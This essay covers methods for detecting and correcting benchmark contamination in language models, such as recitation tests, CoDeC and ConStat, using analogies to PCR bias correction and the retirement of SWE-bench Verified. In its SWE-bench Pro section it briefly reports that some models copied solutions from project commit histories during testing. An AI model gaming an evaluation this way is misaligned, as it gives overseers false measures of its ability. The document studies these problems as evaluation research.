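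Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so Golchin and Surdeanu first give a quiz that contains only altered versions. They then place the originals in positions that the model rarely chose, and correct for the remaining bias. If a model chose option B 10% of the time without the original and 60% of the time with it, the corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 56%. The correction doesn't account for the possibility that a model may choose the original because it reads more naturally than versions with substituted synonyms. The quiz also can't detect near-duplicates, because training on a paraphrase shouldn't make a model more likely to choose the benchmark's wording.

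Another test is to sample many answers to the same question. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) treats unusually similar answers as a sign of memorisation. But a capable model may also answer an easy question nearly the same way every time, and Golchin and Surdeanu consider the method ineffective for tasks with short answers.

The strongest evidence of exact copies comes from models that recite the test. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. After answering, the model often writes more questions in the same format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models do this on 20 benchmarks and checked whether the extra questions came from the rest of the test set. An item counted only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options, and the reference answer, apart from differences in capital letters and spacing.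 The table shows the share of each test set that the models recited.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | 14.4% | 13.8% | 12.6% | 12.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 6.1% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

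Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced the misspelling "examble", which is hard to explain without exposure to the test set. The WinoGrande figures are not evidence of contamination, because the benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, and a model given one sentence can often write the other.

The rule is strict. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, a version with more test cases, probably because the reference programs differ. The test would miss a paraphrase for the same reason, so finding no matches does not show that a model is uncontaminated.

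*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculated the scores with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5 lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 or less. The adjustment assumes that a model cannot solve any item it recites. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66, for example, but the model could presumably write many of those short programs without memorising them.

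Agents sometimes reveal details of a test that are missing from their instructions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks an agent's work with hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned apparent hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked for its instructions, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test enforced. Vocal ranges are fairly conventional, so the model could have guessed them. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who devised the test, found stronger evidence when Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

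### Adding an example to the prompt

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a test called CoDeC. The tester records the average log-probability of the tokens in each benchmark item, then measures it again with another item from the same benchmark placed in front. The model doesn't have to recite anything. An extra example usually helps a model predict an unfamiliar type of text, but if the model was trained on the benchmark, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which the extra example lowers the average log-probability.

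Nearly all training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all unseen ones below 60%, while scores in between were ambiguous. Zawalski and colleagues report an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen training dataset has a 99.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 50%.

CoDeC can detect near-duplicates. Its score for MMLU rose sharply after finetuning on altered or partial versions of the benchmark's questions. But the score also rose for unseen MMLU questions after finetuning on other MMLU questions. A high score therefore shows that the model is familiar with this type of question, but not that any particular question leaked. Legitimate training on a benchmark's training split could probably also produce a high score.

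The test has known errors. A highly varied dataset can score as high as 60% without contamination, because one item does little to help the model predict the next. Unfamiliar labels such as "Question:" lower the score even for training data. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. Comparing several models on the same benchmark helps identify such cases. Larger models also tend to score lower, which Zawalski and colleagues attribute to less reliance on memorisation.

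### An audit without probabilities

CoDeC needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea to models that return only text. They give the model the start of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly. Then they repeat the request with extracts from three similar documents in front. Among the positions where the extracts change the outcome, the score is the share that go from correct to wrong. Only about one position in ten changes, so they test at most 16 positions per document, chosen where the document's wording also appears in the extracts. An audit of 100 documents takes up to 3,200 requests.

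On 11 base models with known training data, the method's AUC was 0.952, close to the 0.961 measured for CoDeC. Three other methods that use only a model's text output had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.73. With a threshold set on other models, the method wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen datasets and detected 116 of 129 seen ones. It was much less accurate for single documents, with an AUC of 0.780, so it can't reliably identify which items leaked.

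The unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, which raises the same concern about dates as before. Lau and colleagues therefore finetuned 14 models on randomly chosen datasets, and the AUC fell to 0.858. They also finetuned a small model on either GSM8K or MBPP. Each time, the dataset used for training scored above 0.5 and the other scored about 0.07, so the score responds to exposure. These experiments used the original texts, so it remains unclear how the method responds to paraphrases.

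The audit produced no reliable result for any of the five commercial models tested. Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about the same on texts they had probably seen as on texts from 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, and produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. Better models are also harder to audit this way, because if a model predicts nearly every token correctly without the extra extracts, adding them changes very few outcomes.

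Detectors worked better on models that had previously been through standard finetuning, and the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.98 for those with known training data. However, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that existing detectors become unreliable on reasoning models after further training, even though the scores can remain inflated. A negative result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a current reasoning model is clean. Testing with new and renumbered items is more useful for these models because it compares only the answers and doesn't rely on traces of memorised text.

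## Can an inflated score be corrected?

Finding that a score is too high is easier than working out what it should have been. Laboratories have corrected for some kinds of PCR bias, but their methods depend on information that is hard to get for a benchmark.

### Working back from a known mixture

Biologists can identify the species in a water sample by using one pair of primers to copy the same gene from all of them. Some species amplify better than others, so the final proportions differ from the starting ones. Shaffer, Allan and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Bias in Metabarcoding*, correct for this with a mock community, a mixture with a known amount of DNA from each species. With a single species, the experimenter can calculate its amplification efficiency from the known starting number and the measured final number, then use it to work back to the starting number in a new sample.

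With several species, the same reasoning works on ratios. Suppose a mock community with equal amounts of herring and cod DNA yields three herring sequences for every cod sequence. If a seawater sample treated the same way yields 60% herring and 40% cod, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, then dividing by three gives a starting ratio of 0.5 to 1, or twice as much cod DNA as herring DNA. *Unraveling multipredator impacts in salmon‐bearing rivers using quantitative DNA metabarcoding* used five such mixtures to estimate how much each kind of prey contributed to river predators' diets.

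The correction assumes that a species amplifies equally well in the mock community and in the real sample. Gimpel and colleagues found some support for this: DNA sequences that amplified poorly among 12,000 others also amplified poorly alone and in a new, smaller mixture. Korvigo, Igolkina and colleagues (2022), in *Be aware of the allele-specific bias and compositional effects in multi-template PCR*, are more doubtful. They note that mock communities are much less diverse than real ones, and cite evidence that a species' efficiency can depend on its share of the mixture. A calibration also depends on the protocol. McLaren, Willis and Callahan (2019), in *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments*, warn that results from different protocols can't be compared quantitatively. Shaffer and colleagues found that changing the protocol mostly affected templates with primer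 mismatches, which include many pseudogenes.

Another method needs no known mixture. *Measuring and mitigating PCR bias in microbiota datasets* splits one sample into portions, amplifies them for between 10 and 35 cycles, and uses the changing proportions to estimate the bias. This can't reveal how well the primers start on the original molecules, as Korvigo and colleagues' model makes clear:

c(t) = (θz/λ)[(1 + λ)^t − 1]

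Here c(t) is the number of copies after t cycles, z is the starting number of molecules, θ is the fraction of those molecules copied per cycle, and λ is the efficiency with which the copies are themselves copied. Because z appears only in the product θz, a thousand pseudogene molecules with θ = 0.02 give the same curve as 20 molecules with θ = 1, however many cycles the experimenter runs.

Biologists can subtract the signal that comes from leftover genomic DNA. *Validation of reference genes for RT-qPCR relative expression analysis* estimates the DNA's share of the signal as 2^(−ΔCq), where ΔCq is the number of cycles by which the control without reverse transcriptase lags behind the full reaction. The method requires enough material for both reactions, and *The correlation between expression profiles measured in single cells* notes that a single cell does not provide enough. Correcting a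 language model's score is similarly difficult, because nobody can remove the effect of near-duplicates from a finished model and test what remains.

### One correction factor for all models?

For a benchmark, the counterpart to a mock community would be a model whose exposure to the test is known. Wei, Li and colleagues came close by putting test items into a model's training data a known number of times. Their method requires the cooperation of whoever trains the model. An outsider would have to measure the effect of exposure in one model and apply the result to another, which works only if the effect is about the same in both.

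Singh's results in *LeakScale* suggest that it isn't. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained from having seen the answers.

| Model | Database tasks | Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.7 | 4.3 |

Gemma gained over three times as much as Mistral on database tasks but less than Mistral on Python tasks. So correcting by model alone would fail too, as would correcting by type of task alone. Singh warns against treating the figures as a universal correction.

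The settings may explain part of the variation. Singh ran the adapters at different strengths, and the two strongest produced the two largest gains. But this doesn't provide a general correction factor, because developers' training methods differ far more than Singh's settings did, and outsiders seldom know the details.

### Estimating the expected score

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) proposes a method for detecting contamination that requires no knowledge of the training data. It defines a model as contaminated if the model does better on a benchmark than one would expect from its score on a similar reference benchmark.

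The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so ConStat first tests a group of reference models on both. It pairs the lowest score on one benchmark with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, then fits a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve, H, converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original. The estimated inflation of a model M is

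δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

where S and S_ref are its scores on the original and reference benchmarks. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% there, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models shows how uncertain the estimate is.

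To check the method, they finetuned small models on half of a benchmark and treated the gap between scores on the two halves as the true inflation. The estimates tracked this gap closely (r² = 0.94). But this assumes that any gain on unseen items is skill. Spiesberger and colleagues' models, finetuned on MuSR duplicates, improved about equally on both halves, so they would have shown almost no inflation by this standard.

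The estimate depends heavily on the reference benchmark. Reworded versions of the original questions reveal only gains tied to the wording, while new questions of the same type also reveal gains tied to particular questions. Among the models finetuned on GSM8K whose contamination was detected with reworded questions, the average estimate was 2.28 times as large with new questions.

Testing a model on a different benchmark of the same skill can reveal a gain confined to the original benchmark, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K. Using MathQA, another math benchmark, as the reference, ConStat estimated that this score was inflated by 39.5 points, which would leave a corrected score of 19.4%. But in this setup, the model had to answer MathQA questions by choosing an option with a single token, while it could write out its reasoning on GSM8K.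 Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the gap. If so, the corrected score would be far too low.

The reference models may be contaminated as well. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others, they found signs of inflation in several, including about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K. They dropped that model but kept two Llama models that they thought were probably contaminated, because removing them might have produced more false alarms. If typical reference models are inflated by 5 points, a model inflated by 8 will seem inflated by only about 3. ConStat therefore estimates how much more inflated a model is than the reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that this is enough for choosing between models.

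### When the inflation cancels

Whether it is enough depends on what the comparison is for. With g = 0, the formula for the inflated score can be rearranged as

A = d·r + s(1 − d·r)

If two models have the same d and r, the difference between their scores is the difference in skill multiplied by (1 − d·r). With d = 0.5 and r = 0.4, a 10-point lead in skill becomes an 8-point lead in score. The error cancels more completely in PCR, where an equal percentage error in two samples leaves the ratio between them exactly right.

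The Soofi S team could recompute its averages without GPQA because it knew which test had leaked. Giving every model the same practice can even out familiarity with a task. Neither remedy makes scores on a test comparable if the models have memorised different amounts of it.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) finetuned open models to reason in Greek and compared variants trained in different ways. They found that 175 of the 450 questions in their logic test shared a 13-gram with the training data, while none of the mathematics or common-sense questions did. The logic questions and some of the training examples came from the same collection. Their checking script had skipped that collection because they assumed they were using it only for testing.

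Removing the 175 questions changed the scores of individual variants by 0.7 to 22.2 points, so subtracting the same number of points from every score could not have corrected the comparison. The remaining questions may have been easier or harder on average, but that alone would probably have changed the scores more evenly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos take the uneven changes as a sign that some variants had memorised more than others.

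Another distortion in the same study involved no duplicates. To enlarge the mathematics test, the researchers translated English problems with a commercial model from the same family that had written much of their training material. The original model scored 95.6% on problems translated by people and 90.7% on the machine-translated ones. Three finetuned variants did slightly better than the original on the machine translations, apparently because they had been trained on that style of Greek. Finetuning seemed to give a lead of 0.6 points when the machine-translated problems were included, but the original model led by 1.1 points on the human translations.

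Even a perfect correction would not have shown which training method was best. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 training runs per method.

### Keeping relatives apart

The overlap in the Greek logic test arose because training and test questions came from one pool. The same problem arises for models trained on proteins or DNA, because homologous sequences, which descend from a common ancestor, often remain similar in sequence and function. If researchers split the sequences at random, a protein can end up in the training set while its counterpart from a closely related species ends up in the test set. A DNA model could likewise train on a gene and be tested on its pseudogene.

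To correct the score, researchers can group the sequences by similarity and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This keeps near-duplicates of test sequences out of the training set, much as placing a primer where the pseudogene differs from the gene keeps the pseudogene from being amplified. The model must then be retrained on the new split, because the old model's training set would still include sequences similar to those in the new test set.

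A lower score after such a split does not by itself prove that the old score was wrong. If users will mostly study proteins with well-known relatives, a random split may better predict the model's usefulness. If they want predictions for unfamiliar families, the stricter split is the right test. Benchmark designers could make a similar split by grouping problems that share a solution, but they would have to decide how alike two solutions must be to count as one family.

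### Replacing SWE-bench Verified

It is often simpler to abandon a benchmark than to correct its scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real repairs to open-source Python projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

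Faulty tests can make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%.

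Contamination can make scores too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models about the tasks, and each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but not how many points the exposure added to their scores.

The two faults also interact, because memory helps most on tasks that skill alone can hardly solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. Correcting the tests would remove some of the advantage of memory, but the models would still have seen many of the repairs to the software.

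OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its check had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. One review found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and another, by software engineers, found 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

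These figures are hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3% unless models passed a fair number of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. On others, models may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements. Solutions also leaked during testing, which cleaner training data would not have prevented. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

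### Refreshed, private and protected tests

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing. This is expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues note that GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000. The expense explains the interest in updating old benchmarks automatically, but the 20 methods they compared offered no consistent protection.

Besides resistance to contamination, they measure fidelity, the share of questions on which a clean model's result stays the same after the benchmark is updated. An update can seem to restore the right score and still have low fidelity, because a model could get two questions out of five right both times, but a different two. Leaving the benchmark alone gives perfect fidelity but may give poor resistance, while replacing its mathematics problems with history questions could do the reverse. None of the 20 methods did well on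 both measures.

Refreshed benchmarks regularly add new questions. LiveBench draws on recent material, and LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new programming problems. Recent questions are less likely to have been copied into training data, although they can still resemble older problems. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a changing test makes progress harder to track. If a new model scores 5 points higher on this year's questions than an old one did on last year's, the new questions may be easier. Testing both models on both sets would help, as long as the old model is still available.

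Private benchmarks keep the same questions but hide them, which makes independent checking harder. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a compromise in which designers would replace the published text of each question with the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading it. A model could continue from those numbers to an answer, but standard training would not work without the text. The numbers would have to be translated for each model, and the proposal relies on recent research into how to do that.

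Hiding the questions protects mainly against copying. It does nothing about near-duplicates that people wrote independently, like many of those for MBPP.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. They measure this with the index

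S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

The finding about privacy is weak because only four of the benchmarks were private. The index also depends on a debatable choice by Akhtar and colleagues to base the standard error on the square root of the number of questions, which they made to stop very large tests from dominating the results. For a 1,000-question test with top scores of 90% and 88%, this gives an index of 0.94, while using the full number of questions would give 0.13. They report that using the full number leaves the ranking of benchmarks largely intact but moves most of them into a different saturation category.

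Saturation and contamination are different problems. A private test that no model has seen will saturate if all the leading models master the skill, and its high scores will then be accurate. A contaminated test may remain unsaturated if some models have seen much more of it than others, because this can widen the gaps between their scores. Similar saturation in public and private benchmarks is therefore not evidence that hiding a test fails to prevent contamination.
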